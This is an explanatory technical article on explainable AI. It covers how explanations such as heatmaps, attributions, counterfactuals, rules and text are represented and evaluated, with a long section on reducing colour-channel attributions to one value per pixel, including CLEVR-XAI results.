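# How explanations of AI decisions are represented: heatmaps, feature scores, graphs, counterfactuals, rules and text

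## What an explanation is and the space it is written in

A classifier is a computer program that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of answers. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or a loan application "refused". Engineers train a classifier rather than writing its rules by hand. They adjust a large set of internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match those in a collection of past cases. A large neural network has millions or billions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why one application was refused. Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field that tries to explain such decisions. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation, in terms a person can understand, of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour.

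A very small model makes this concrete. It has two inputs, an applicant's income and number of missed payments, and it computes

score = 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.8 × missed payments − 1.5

A score of 0 or above means approval. An applicant with an income of 30 thousand and one missed payment scores 1.5 − 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.8 and is refused. This formula is short enough to explain without a special method. It is useful here because a reader can check any explanation of it against the arithmetic, which is impossible with a large network.

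Most methods in the field produce post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes for a model that has already been trained. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as the loan formula or a short decision tree. *SoK* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024), a survey of attacks on explanation methods, notes that a separate procedure works with many kinds of model and lets engineers improve the model and the explainer independently, but that the explanation may not match what the model computed. Readable models do not necessarily avoid this problem. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that set how strongly it draws on each word. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that view.

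An explanation can concern one decision or the whole model. Nauta and colleagues write e(f(x)) for a local explanation, which accounts for the output of model f on a single input x, and e(f) for a global one. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives a rejected loan application as its example of the local kind. A global explanation of the loan model might be that each missed payment counts against any applicant as much as having 16 thousand less income.

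Many local explanations consist of attributions, numbers that express how much each part of the input counted towards the output. For the refused applicant, the obvious attributions are +1.5 for income and −0.8 for the missed payment. These implicitly compare the applicant with an imaginary one who has zero in both columns. If we instead compare the applicant with someone who earns 50, has a clean record and scores 1.0, income contributes −1.0 and the missed payment still contributes −0.8. The contribution of income has changed sign, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both sets of attributions are correct, and each adds up to the difference between the applicant's score and that of the comparison case, or baseline. Readers therefore need to know the baseline to interpret an attribution.

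### The explanation space

Noppel and Wressnegger put the matter in terms of functions. An input x is a list of numbers from an input space X. The model is a function f: X → Y that returns one probability for each possible class, and the class with the highest probability is the decision. An explanation method is then another function,

h: X × Θ → E

where Θ is the set of all models. The function takes an input and a model and returns an element of E, the explanation space. A "white box" method has access to the model's weights. A "black box" method can only feed in inputs and observe the outputs.

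The simplest choice is to give E the same shape as X. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 input values, and a method can return an attribution for each. But people want to know about places in the picture, and seldom about a single colour value, so E usually has one number for each of the 50,176 pixels. The method then has to combine the three colour attributions into one, for instance by averaging them or taking the largest. In other kinds of explanation, E has little to do with the shape of the input. Noppel and Wressnegger list counterfactual explanations (changed versions of the input that receive a different decision), surrogate models (simple models that imitate a complex one), rule sets, comparisons of two cases, and multimodal explanations that combine media, such as text about an image.

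That list doesn't quite fit their own definition, which describes E as the space for which a method determines relevance values, because a rule or a sentence need not assign a value to every feature. It seems better to define E more broadly, as the set of objects in which a method expresses its explanations. However, Noppel and Wressnegger assume that E comes with a distance between explanations, and the broader definition makes that distance harder to specify. Two heatmaps (pictures in which colour or brightness stands for attribution) can be compared by subtracting one from the other, pixel by pixel, but there is no equally obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences.

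The shape of E also doesn't determine what its entries mean. The attributions for the refused applicant are the pair (1.5, −0.8). A counterfactual explanation for the same person is the pair (30, 0), the same income with no missed payments, which scores exactly 0 and is approved. Both pairs have one number per column, but the attributions are in points of score, while the counterfactual is an application that somebody could file.

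### Leaving the input space

Time series show most clearly that E is a choice. A classifier receives a recording of engine noise as a list of readings, one per time step, and an ordinary heatmap marks some of those steps as important. But if the decision depends on pitch, no single time step can explain it, because pitch is a pattern across many steps.

Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, get around this without retraining anything. They take a reversible transform F, such as the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of frequencies. The transformed input is z = F(x). They then wrap the original model M in a new one,

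M′(z) = M(F⁻¹(z))

which turns the frequencies back into a signal and runs M on it. M′ gives the same output as M in every case, but its inputs are now frequencies, so any existing attribution method applied to M′ returns one number per frequency.

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, tried a related method on a classifier they had built by hand, so they knew how it worked. The classifier separates waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz using two filters, one for frequencies below 2.5 Hz and one for those above. They explained it with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity along a straight path from a baseline to the input. Over time steps, the explanation was a periodic pattern of highlighted points that gave little idea of what the model was doing. Over frequencies, it was a single component, at 1 Hz or at 4 Hz. The attributions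 in both versions add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and on the baseline, but they divide that total differently. This is a clear demonstration, although the model was built to make frequency the right unit.

Results for trained networks are less consistent. Rezaei and Liu replaced every part of the input that had a non-negligible attribution with a default value and counted how often the predicted label flipped. They also scored sparsity, from 0 for attributions spread evenly to 1 for everything on one part. They tested DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, on a ResNet-type network and a dataset of engine noise. Moving from the time domain to the frequency domain raised the share of labels that flipped from 52 to 97 per cent, and sparsity from 0.58 to 0.92. With a different network, InceptionTime, replacing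 the parts DeepLIFT highlighted flipped no labels in any of the five spaces they tried, so a better space does not help when a method fails for other reasons. They also assume that sparser explanations are easier to understand, which is reasonable, but the flip test does not measure this.

Other alternatives sometimes work better than frequency. For heartbeat recordings, Rezaei and Liu used the differences between consecutive readings, so that a flat stretch becomes a run of zeros. With ResNet and DeepLIFT, this raised flips on one heartbeat dataset from 4 per cent in the time domain to 100 per cent. For electricity consumption, they shifted each series so that its lowest value was zero. Engineers usually rescale such series to an average of zero before training, after which zero no longer means "no power used". Many attribution methods treat zero as the absence of any signal, so this rescaling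 creates the same baseline problem as in the loan applicant example.

A single space may also hide something. Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, built signals containing both a short distinctive shape and a dominant frequency. The time-domain attributions picked out the shape and the frequency-domain attributions picked out the frequency. To detect such cases they borrowed the uncertainty principle from signal processing: if a signal of length N is non-zero at N_t time steps and N_f frequencies, then N_t × N_f ≥ N. With 400 time steps, a signal confined to 10 of them must spread over at least 40 frequencies. Attributions that sit on 10 steps and 10 frequencies therefore cannot be two views of one feature. (In practice the authors use a version that tolerates small non-zero values.)

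For ResNet with DeepLIFT, 76 per cent of the two-feature signals in one class broke the bound, but none in the other class did. For both ResNet and a plainer network, LIME, which fits a surrogate model around one input, broke the bound in at least 78 per cent of cases even on signals containing only one of the features. A violation proves that the two sets of attributions point to different things, but not that the model used both.

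### Question, units and display

Moving from time steps to frequencies changed the units of the explanation but not the question it answered, which was still what counted towards the output. Discussions of XAI often conflate three choices that a designer can make separately: the question, the units and the display. The refused loan example shows how the question and the display can vary independently.

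| Question | As numbers | As a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| What counted? | Income +1.5, missed payments −0.8 | Your income raised your score and your missed payment lowered it. |
| What would change the result? | Missed payments 1 → 0, or income 30 → 46 | With no missed payments, or an income of 46 thousand, you would have got the loan. |

The difference between the questions matters because an applicant who reads that income raised the score might conclude that income was not the problem, even though a higher income would have secured the loan despite the missed payment.

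Units are the pieces an explanation refers to, such as pixels or superpixels (patches of neighbouring pixels treated as one) in an image, words in a text, columns in a table or nodes in a graph. The designer usually picks them, not the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim call them "cognitive chunks" and ask what form they take, how many there are and whether they combine into larger structures. A doctor may think of "neurological disorder" as one chunk, while the data has a dozen diagnosis codes for it.

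*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a user study, displayed attributions as an interactive bar chart and an if-then rule as a table with one condition per row, though the rule could as easily have been written as a sentence. *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses language models to turn counterfactual table rows into prose, with a loan refusal as an example.

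### Three ways of sorting the forms

Surveys classify these forms in different ways. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) reviews more than 70 surveys available by early 2021. Three of the classifications focus particularly on what a method outputs.

*Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) uses five formats: numeric, rules, textual, visual and mixed. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) organizes explanations by data type, listing those available for tables, images and text. Nauta and colleagues use 14 categories, including "other".

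| Explanation | Vilone and Longo | Bodria and colleagues | Nauta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap over an image | Visual | Saliency map | Heatmap |
| Scores on table columns | Numeric | Feature importance | Feature importance |
| If-then rules | Rules | Rule-based | Decision rules |
| Sentence in ordinary language | Textual | No type in their overview | Text |
| Typical examples of a class | Mixed | Prototypes | Prototypes |
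| Counterfactual | Mostly mixed; some numeric or rules | Counterfactuals | No separate type |

The sharpest disagreement is over counterfactuals. Bodria and colleagues treat them as a separate form of explanation for all three kinds of data. Their examples include a handwritten 3 altered until the model classifies it as an 8, and "the movie is not that bad" with the "not" removed. Nauta and colleagues don't give counterfactuals their own category, because they answer a different type of question and can do so in any of the existing forms. Vilone and Longo classify most of them as "mixed" because they take the format of the input, but classify a method that returns the size of the change needed as numeric.

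The surveys differ partly because they have different purposes. Nauta and colleagues drew their boundaries where they expected evaluation to differ, while Bodria and colleagues wanted to guide readers from a model to a compatible method. Still, the changed application (30, 0) does not fit easily into the view of Nauta and colleagues, because it is not a score, a rule, a heatmap or a typical example. A counterfactual specifies both the question and the kind of object that answers it, a point in the input space, but not how that point is displayed. It is therefore more than a question, and Bodria and colleagues have reason to list it separately.

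Later papers still differ on how to classify explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists counterfactuals as a type alongside feature importances, rules, examples and concepts. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) groups them with prototypes as "example-based", and includes anchors in that group even though an anchor is an if-then rule. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) puts "textual", which is a form of display, in the same list as "counterfactual", which is a kind of question.

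### Fidelity, faithfulness and forward simulation

An explanation in any form can be true or false of the model it describes. When the explanation is itself a model that can make decisions, called a surrogate, a simple test is its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the model it imitates.

The rule "approve if there are no missed payments" can serve as a surrogate for the loan formula. Five applicants have incomes and missed payments of (30, 1), (50, 0), (40, 0), (50, 2) and (60, 1). The rule agrees with the formula on all but the last, whom the formula approves with a score of 0.7, so its fidelity is 80 per cent. Without that applicant, its fidelity would be 100 per cent, even though the rule doesn't use income, which the formula uses in every score.

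Faithfulness, the stricter notion, is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this combination may be the worst. They also argue that faithfulness has to come in degrees. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means it will not match the model's behavior on some inputs, and nearly every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts both the distinction and the idea of degrees.

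Researchers use different names for the same ideas, and two papers that report "faithfulness" may be reporting quite different measurements. Nauta and colleagues call faithfulness "correctness" and plausibility "coherence". Bodria and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the importance scores and the drop in the model's performance as features are removed. Rezaei and Liu use it for the percentage of flipped labels.

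A heatmap or a sentence cannot make decisions, so it has no fidelity in the strict sense, but a person can use it to predict how the model will behave. Doshi-Velez and Kim define two such tests. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person has to say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

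Such tests are easy to get wrong. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) found three earlier studies that used the same cases to explain the model and to test people's predictions, so participants could recall an answer without understanding anything. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a predictor guess the model's answer to an altered question twice, first without the explanation and then with it, so any improvement is due to the explanation.

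Researchers disagree about how far simulation measures faithfulness. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats it as evidence of both faithfulness and intelligibility, with caveats. Jacovi and Goldberg count forward simulation among the existing tests of faithfulness, but warn against inferring faithfulness from how well people perform when a model assists them. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task by learning to distrust the odd-looking cases, even though the highlights would be false every time.

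Faithful attributions can also lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose someone knows the exact attributions for the refused applicant, +1.5 and −0.8, and has to predict the decision for another applicant, who earns 50 and has missed two payments. Scaling the attributions gives 2.5 − 1.6 = 0.9, compared with 0.7 for the refused applicant, but the person can't tell whether 0.9 is enough because the attributions leave out the formula's constant of −1.5. Including it gives −0.6, a refusal. A wrong guess would therefore not be evidence that the attributions were unfaithful.

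## Reducing colour channels to one value per pixel

An attribution method that scores every colour value of a photograph returns a c × h × w array, with c channels (3 for red, green and blue), h rows and w columns. A heatmap shows only one value per pixel, so it needs an h × w array. Channel reduction, also called pooling or aggregation, converts the c attributions at each pixel to a single number.

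There is no standard function for reducing colour channels to one value per pixel. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) found no consensus in the literature and tried ten functions. The choice of function can reverse the ranking of two pixels in a heatmap, even when the model, image and attribution method stay the same.

### Five rules on three pixels

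R₁, …, R_c are the attributions of the c colour channels at one pixel position. For example, three pixels might have the red, green and blue attributions A (0.6, −0.5, −0.1), B (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and C (−0.7, 0.1, 0).

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | R₁ + … + R_c | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | B, A, C |
| Mean | (R₁ + … + R_c) / c | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | B, A, C |
| Maximum | largest Rᵢ | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | A, B, C |
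| Maximum absolute value | largest Rᵢ after removing minus signs | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | C, A, B |
| Root mean square | √((R₁² + … + R_c²) / c) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.41 | A, C, B |

The sum and the mean always rank pixels in the same order, because they differ only by the factor c. No other two rules give the same order here, and each of the three pixels ranks first under at least one rule.

When the channel scores are summed or averaged, positive and negative values can cancel. A pixel with a strong effect through its red channel and an equally strong opposite effect through green and blue combined scores 0, the same as a pixel the model ignored. *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari, 2022) illustrates this with the values −1, 1, 0, 0, which have the same mean as four zeros.

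Taking the maximum across channels avoids this but can hide negative values. Pixel C counted mainly against the output, with −0.7 on red, but its maximum of +0.1 makes it look like weak support. The result is negative only if every channel is negative.

The maximum absolute value and the root mean square discard the sign. A pixel with attributions (−0.6, 0.5, 0.1), the opposite of A, gets the same score as A. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, warn that these two rules can therefore change what an explanation means when the method distinguishes evidence for a prediction from evidence against it.

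Most of the rules also change the total of the scores, which for Integrated Gradients equals the change in output from the baseline to the image. The nine numbers above add up to 0, and so do the three sums, but the three maxima add up to 0.9 and the three maximum absolute values to 1.5. Under every rule, the reader can no longer tell which channel mattered, since a sum of 0.6 could come from (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) or from red alone.

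Bertolini and colleagues propose another option, the variance across channels, because it leaves more of the heatmap near zero than the mean absolute value does. But a pixel like B, whose three attributions are equal, has a variance of 0 and so doesn't show up in the heatmap, even though it is the only one of the three pixels whose channels all supported the output.

Which loss is tolerable depends on what the attributions measure. If they are contributions in units of the model's output, as with Integrated Gradients, adding them makes sense. A gradient is instead the rate at which the output changes as one input value changes, so the sum of a pixel's three gradients measures the effect of brightening red, green and blue by the same small amount. If A's numbers are gradients, brightening the pixel evenly would do nothing, but making it redder and less green would change the output considerably.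 The maximum absolute value gives the largest effect per unit of change in any one channel. The root mean square, multiplied by √3, gives the largest effect per unit of distance in colour space. Both are sensible measures of the model's sensitivity to the pixel, for which the sign may not matter.

### Where the maximum came from, and what software does now

Taking the maximum over colour channels began with gradient methods. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed the gradient of a class score with respect to each input value. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues' *There and Back Again* (2020) describes the 2013 paper's rule for combining the channels as taking the maximum absolute value. DEEL-AI's *Saliency Maps*, a documentation page for the attribution library Xplique, gives the same formula and presents it as faithful to the original.

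For its other gradient-based methods, however, Xplique takes the mean. DEEL-AI's *API* page lists the mean, minimum, maximum and sum as options, plus one that leaves the channels unreduced, and explains that the Saliency method uses the maximum "to comply with the paper". A user who switches from Saliency to Integrated Gradients in Xplique without changing the settings therefore also changes the reduction rule.

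Other libraries use different rules. Julia-XAI's *Getting started* guide takes the norm of the channels by default and offers the sum as an alternative. Pixel A would be the strongest of the three pixels under this norm, but blank under Xplique's mean. Zennit's *Visualizing Results* page describes the sum or the "absolute sum" as the common way to remove the colour channel. According to TruLens' *Visualization Methods*, the library combines the channels only if users turn on a setting, and otherwise shows the attributions as a colour image. Captum's plotting code can keep only the positive values, only the negative values or the absolute values.

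### When the sum is not the attribution of the pixel

Shapley values give each colour channel a share of the model's output, but the sum of a pixel's channel values can differ from the Shapley value the pixel would get if its channels were treated as a single feature.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players. In an explanation the players are inputs. All of them start at their baseline values and then switch to their actual values one at a time, in some order, and each player receives the change in output that occurs when it switches. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. With n players, and v(S) for the output when the players in set S have switched,

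φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum over all n! orders of [v(players before i, and i) − v(players before i)]

Suppose a model multiplies three numbers: the red and green values of pixel P and the red value of pixel Q. All three are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the image, so the output stays at 0 until the last of them switches to 1, when it becomes 1. Each number switches last in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. Summing over channels gives P a value of 2/3 and Q a value of 1/3.

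If the whole of pixel P is instead one player, its channels switch together. There are then two players and two orders, and each pixel comes last once, so each receives 1/2. If the model needed all three channels of P, summing the channel values would give P 3/4 and the other pixel 1/4, a wider gap than before, but treating pixels as players would still give each 1/2.

Both divisions are correct. The first credits P for supplying two of the three necessary numbers, while the second reflects that either pixel alone can bring the output to 0. They give the same result whenever the output is a sum of terms that each depend on a single pixel, because then no credit has to be shared between pixels. This is rarely the case in neural networks, which combine neighbouring pixels from their first layer onwards.

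Integrated Gradients doesn't have this problem. On the straight path from baseline to image, where all three numbers equal t, the gradient for each is t², and integrating it from 0 to 1 gives an attribution of 1/3. If a single variable controls both channels of P, its gradient is 2t² and its attribution is 2/3, which equals the sum of the two channels' attributions. The sum also suits layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network. LRP splits each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, so the total stays constant. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) pools the LRP values of each pixel's red, green and blue components. Of the five rules above, only the sum keeps the total constant when the channels are combined.

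With Shapley values, it is better to choose the units that will receive values before computing anything. Many applications already do this, since SHAP (a family of methods that estimate Shapley values) and LIME assign one value to a whole image segment, as Tětková and colleagues note. The choice of units also extends beyond colour channels. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) discusses the relevance of any set of neurons, such as those in a patch, a superpixel or an entire channel across all positions.

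### CLEVR-XAI: ten rules against a known answer

To find out which rule works best, researchers need images for which the correct heatmap is known. Arras and colleagues built such a collection, CLEVR-XAI, from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions about them. It has 10,000 images, each showing 3 to 10 simple solids of varying colour, material, size and shape on a plain grey surface. It also has 39,761 simple questions, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and 100,000 complex ones that involve comparing, counting or locating objects. For a simple question, the correct region (the "mask") consists of the pixels of the one object the question is about.

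The model being explained takes images of 128 by 128 pixels and answers 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly. The target object covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels on average, so a uniform heatmap would put less than 3 per cent of its total value on the object.

Arras and colleagues score a heatmap in two ways, both of which run from 0 to 1:

- Mass accuracy is the sum of the heatmap's values inside the mask divided by the sum of all its values.
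- Rank accuracy takes the K highest-valued pixels, where K is the number of pixels in the mask, and reports the share of them that lie inside it.

Both measures assume a heatmap without negative values, so the ten reduction rules never return a negative value. Arras published code for six of them. The other four first set every negative attribution to zero. There are only four because the three rules based on sums would give the same result after that step. The table shows the results of the ten rules for pixels A, B and C, and the mass accuracy if A is the object and B and C are background.

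| Rule | A | B | C | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of the sum | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sum, with a negative result set to 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.46 |
| Maximum absolute value | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| L2 norm, √(R₁² + R₂² + R₃²) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Squared L2 norm | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Negatives to 0, then sum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
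| Negatives to 0, then maximum | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| Negatives to 0, then L2 norm | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| Negatives to 0, then squared L2 norm | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

The same nine attributions can score anywhere from 0 to 0.73, depending on how the channels are combined. The names of the methods can also mislead. In Arras's code, "sum,abs" adds the values and then takes the absolute value of the total, which gives A a score of 0. The example in Zennit's guide takes the absolute values first and then adds them, which gives A a score of 1.2.

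Arras and colleagues tested ten attribution methods. For each method, they chose the reduction rule and other settings that gave the highest accuracy, separately for the two measures. The maximum absolute value gave the highest rank accuracy for every method that needs a reduction rule. The squared L2 norm, with or without the negatives, gave the highest mass accuracy.

| Method | Winning rule for mass accuracy | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
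|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | Squared L2 norm | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Excitation Backprop | Squared L2 norm | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | Negatives to 0, then squared L2 norm | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | Squared L2 norm | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Gradient | Squared L2 norm | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient × Input | Squared L2 norm | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Deconvnet | Negatives to 0, then squared L2 norm | 0.18 | 0.21 |
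| Grad-CAM | None needed | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Excitation Backprop is a form of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Deconvnet drops negative signals during the backward pass.

Squaring unsurprisingly gives the best mass accuracy, since it helps any heatmap whose highest values are mostly inside the mask. If a pixel inside the mask has the value 3 and one outside has the value 1, the mask holds 75 per cent of the total; after squaring, the values are 9 and 1 and the mask holds 90 per cent. Squaring cannot affect rank accuracy, because it leaves the order of the pixels unchanged. For the plain Gradient method, the best-scoring variant squared each gradient before reduction, and the squared L2 norm then squared it again, so each pixel's value was a sum of fourth powers.

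The two accuracies in each row therefore belong to different heatmaps, and no single LRP heatmap scored both 0.85 and 0.72. Grad-CAM needs no reduction rule, but its two scores come from heatmaps computed at different layers. Arras and colleagues report each method only at its best rule, so the scores are upper limits for somebody who uses a library's default rule, and the size of the loss is unknown. They acknowledge that users normally have no correct answer to tune against.

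I still trust the broad ranking. Ten rules are few compared with almost 40,000 questions, so luck in choosing the rule can't explain gaps like the one between 0.85 and 0.49. Arras and colleagues then applied the tuned settings unchanged to the complex questions and found largely the same order, although these questions use the same images. On the strictest mask, mass accuracy was 0.82 for LRP and 0.67 for Integrated Gradients. Other settings also mattered a good deal. Integrated Gradients' accuracy fell to 0.27 with a black baseline instead of the average colour.

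The masks rest on the assumption that the model relies on the object the question is about. But a model could also judge an object's shape from its shadow, which the masks leave out. Arras and colleagues checked this by restricting the test to questions about colour, which the model can answer only from the object itself. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02, so the assumption seems reasonable here.

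### The same step inside a network

Channel reduction also happens deeper in the network, where there are many more channels. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each position. The final stack in VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, has 512 maps, and a method that makes a heatmap from them has to combine them into one.

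Grad-CAM does this in two steps. Let f be the score of the class to be explained and Aᵏ the k-th feature map, with h rows and w columns. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over all positions to get one weight per map:

αₖ = (1/(h × w)) × the sum over all positions (i, j) of ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero:

H = ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + … + α_KAᴷ)

ReLU returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. The reduction is a weighted sum, and ReLU sets negative values to 0 only after the summation, so the channels can cancel each other. Software then enlarges H to the size of the image.

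Suppose a photograph has a cat on the left and a dog on the right. One feature map responds to the cat, with the value 4 on the left and 0 on the right. Another responds to the dog, with 0 on the left and 3 on the right. For the class "cat", the weights are 0.3 and −0.3. The left side gets 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and the right side gets −0.3 × 3 = −0.9, which ReLU turns into 0. For the class "dog", the weights swap signs, and only the right side has a value above 0 after ReLU.

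Arras and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's last place in CLEVR-XAI to the averaging of gradients, which dilutes the information they carry. Their model makes this worse because it has only 24 final feature maps and computes them before it processes the question. For a given image, Grad-CAM can therefore only mix the same 24 maps in different proportions, whatever the question. The maps are also coarse, because four layers that each roughly halve the width reduce it from 128 pixels to 7 cells. One cell covers more than 300 pixels of the image, while a small target object covers 189 on average. When Arras and colleagues kept only objects larger than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55.

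### Extract and aggregate

Rebuffi and colleagues found a common pattern in several of these methods. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so during training the gradient for those weights is a sum with one term per position. A position with a large term would change the model more in a training step, and they interpret this as importance. The method first extracts the term at each position, which is a vector or a matrix, and then aggregates it into one number.

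To do this anywhere in a network, they imagine an extra layer that leaves its input unchanged and ask how training would alter its weights. Let g be the gradient at one position and x the activations there, each with one entry per channel. If the imaginary layer adds a constant to each channel, the term extracted at that position is g. If it multiplies each channel by a factor, the term is the list of products gₖxₖ. If it is a convolution that mixes channels, the term is a matrix holding the product of each entry of g with each entry of x.

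Rebuffi and colleagues propose NormGrad for matrices, which takes the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For the simplest convolution, this equals the length of g times the length of x. A variant, selective NormGrad, takes the products gₖxₖ, drops the negative ones and computes the norm of the rest.

The next table shows the results of these for g = (3, −4) and x = (1, 2). The last two columns give Pointing Game scores for two networks on the PASCAL VOC photographs, using each method's best layer. The scores show how often, as a percentage, the highest point of a heatmap falls on or within 15 pixels of the object it is supposed to explain.

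| Extracted term | Aggregation | Method | Example | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | Maximum absolute value | Gradient | 4 | 83.9 | 86.6 |
| g | Sum | Gradient (sum) | −1 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
| gₖxₖ | Sum | Linear approximation | −5 | 90.2 | 86.4 |
| gₖxₖ | Negatives to 0, then norm | Selective NormGrad | 3 | 87.4 | 86.0 |
| Matrix | Norm | NormGrad | 11.2 | 84.6 | 81.9 |

The two gradient rows are particularly useful because they differ only in aggregation, whereas CLEVR-XAI reports one aggregation rule per method. The maximum beats the sum by about 4 points on one network and 10 on the other. But for the products gₖxₖ, the plain sum does at least as well as the norm of the positive part. This fits the distinction between sensitivities and contributions. Gradients of different channels have no common unit that would make their sum meaningful, while gradient times activation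 estimates each channel's contribution to the score. However, the Pointing Game measures whether a heatmap finds an object, which is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

Rebuffi and colleagues also explain why Grad-CAM fails at earlier layers, where it mostly scores below the 69.6 per cent from always pointing at the centre of the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient, which gives every position the same weights. Any difference between cat and dog therefore has to come from the feature maps, but early maps respond to edges and textures that both animals have.

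### Keeping only positive values

Some later methods remove negative values before combining channels. Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients before summing over positions, so a feature map whose gradients are mostly negative still gets a positive weight if a few are positive. FullGrad, which also includes contributions from the network's internal constants, takes absolute values. The resulting heatmaps look clean and follow the outlines of objects, even at early layers.

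*Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab, 2020) shows that these outlines may have little to do with the prediction. The paper's only change to Grad-CAM is to take absolute values before summing over channels. In the cat and dog example, the left side now gets 1.2 and the right side 0.9 for the class "cat". The heatmap for "dog" is the same, because the weights swap signs but the absolute values don't change.

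For ordinary Grad-CAM on VGG-16, the correlation between the heatmaps for the classes with the highest and lowest predicted probabilities was 0.03. For the absolute-value version, it was 0.69 at the last layer and between 0.94 and 0.99 at earlier layers. It was 0.37 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.48 for FullGrad.

Their second test modifies the Pointing Game, using images with several kinds of object. The restricted version uses the heatmap for the model's top class for every class in the image. Accuracy should drop sharply if heatmaps differ by class. It fell from 74.1 to 48.9 per cent for Grad-CAM, but only from 60.4 to 58.1 per cent for the absolute-value version. The absolute-value heatmaps also hardly changed when Khakzar and colleagues replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers.

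They found the same problem in methods that discard negative signals during the backward pass. The correlation between the most and least likely class was 0.99 for Guided Backpropagation and for the form of LRP equivalent to Excitation Backprop. This is hard to reconcile with the CLEVR-XAI results, where Excitation Backprop came second and the winning version of LRP used the same rule in all hidden layers.

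Both results can be right. In CLEVR-XAI, the correct region depends on the question, not the answer. A heatmap that highlights the cyan sphere gets a full score whether it explains "metal" or "rubber", so a method can do well by finding the object the network is processing, without showing what favoured one answer over the other. With a photograph of a cat and a dog, there is no question to select an object, so a heatmap that ignores the class explains very little. A high score on CLEVR-XAI is therefore good evidence that a heatmap shows which part of the image the model used, but weak evidence that it shows why the model gave its answer.

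### Channels that mean different things

Red, green and blue describe the same surface in the same kind of unit, but other images combine measurements that have little in common. The camera that Tětková and colleagues used to image grain also records ultraviolet, near-infrared and height, although their model received only the three colours. In medical imaging, the channels are often different scans of the same organ, and a doctor may want to know which scan the model relied on.

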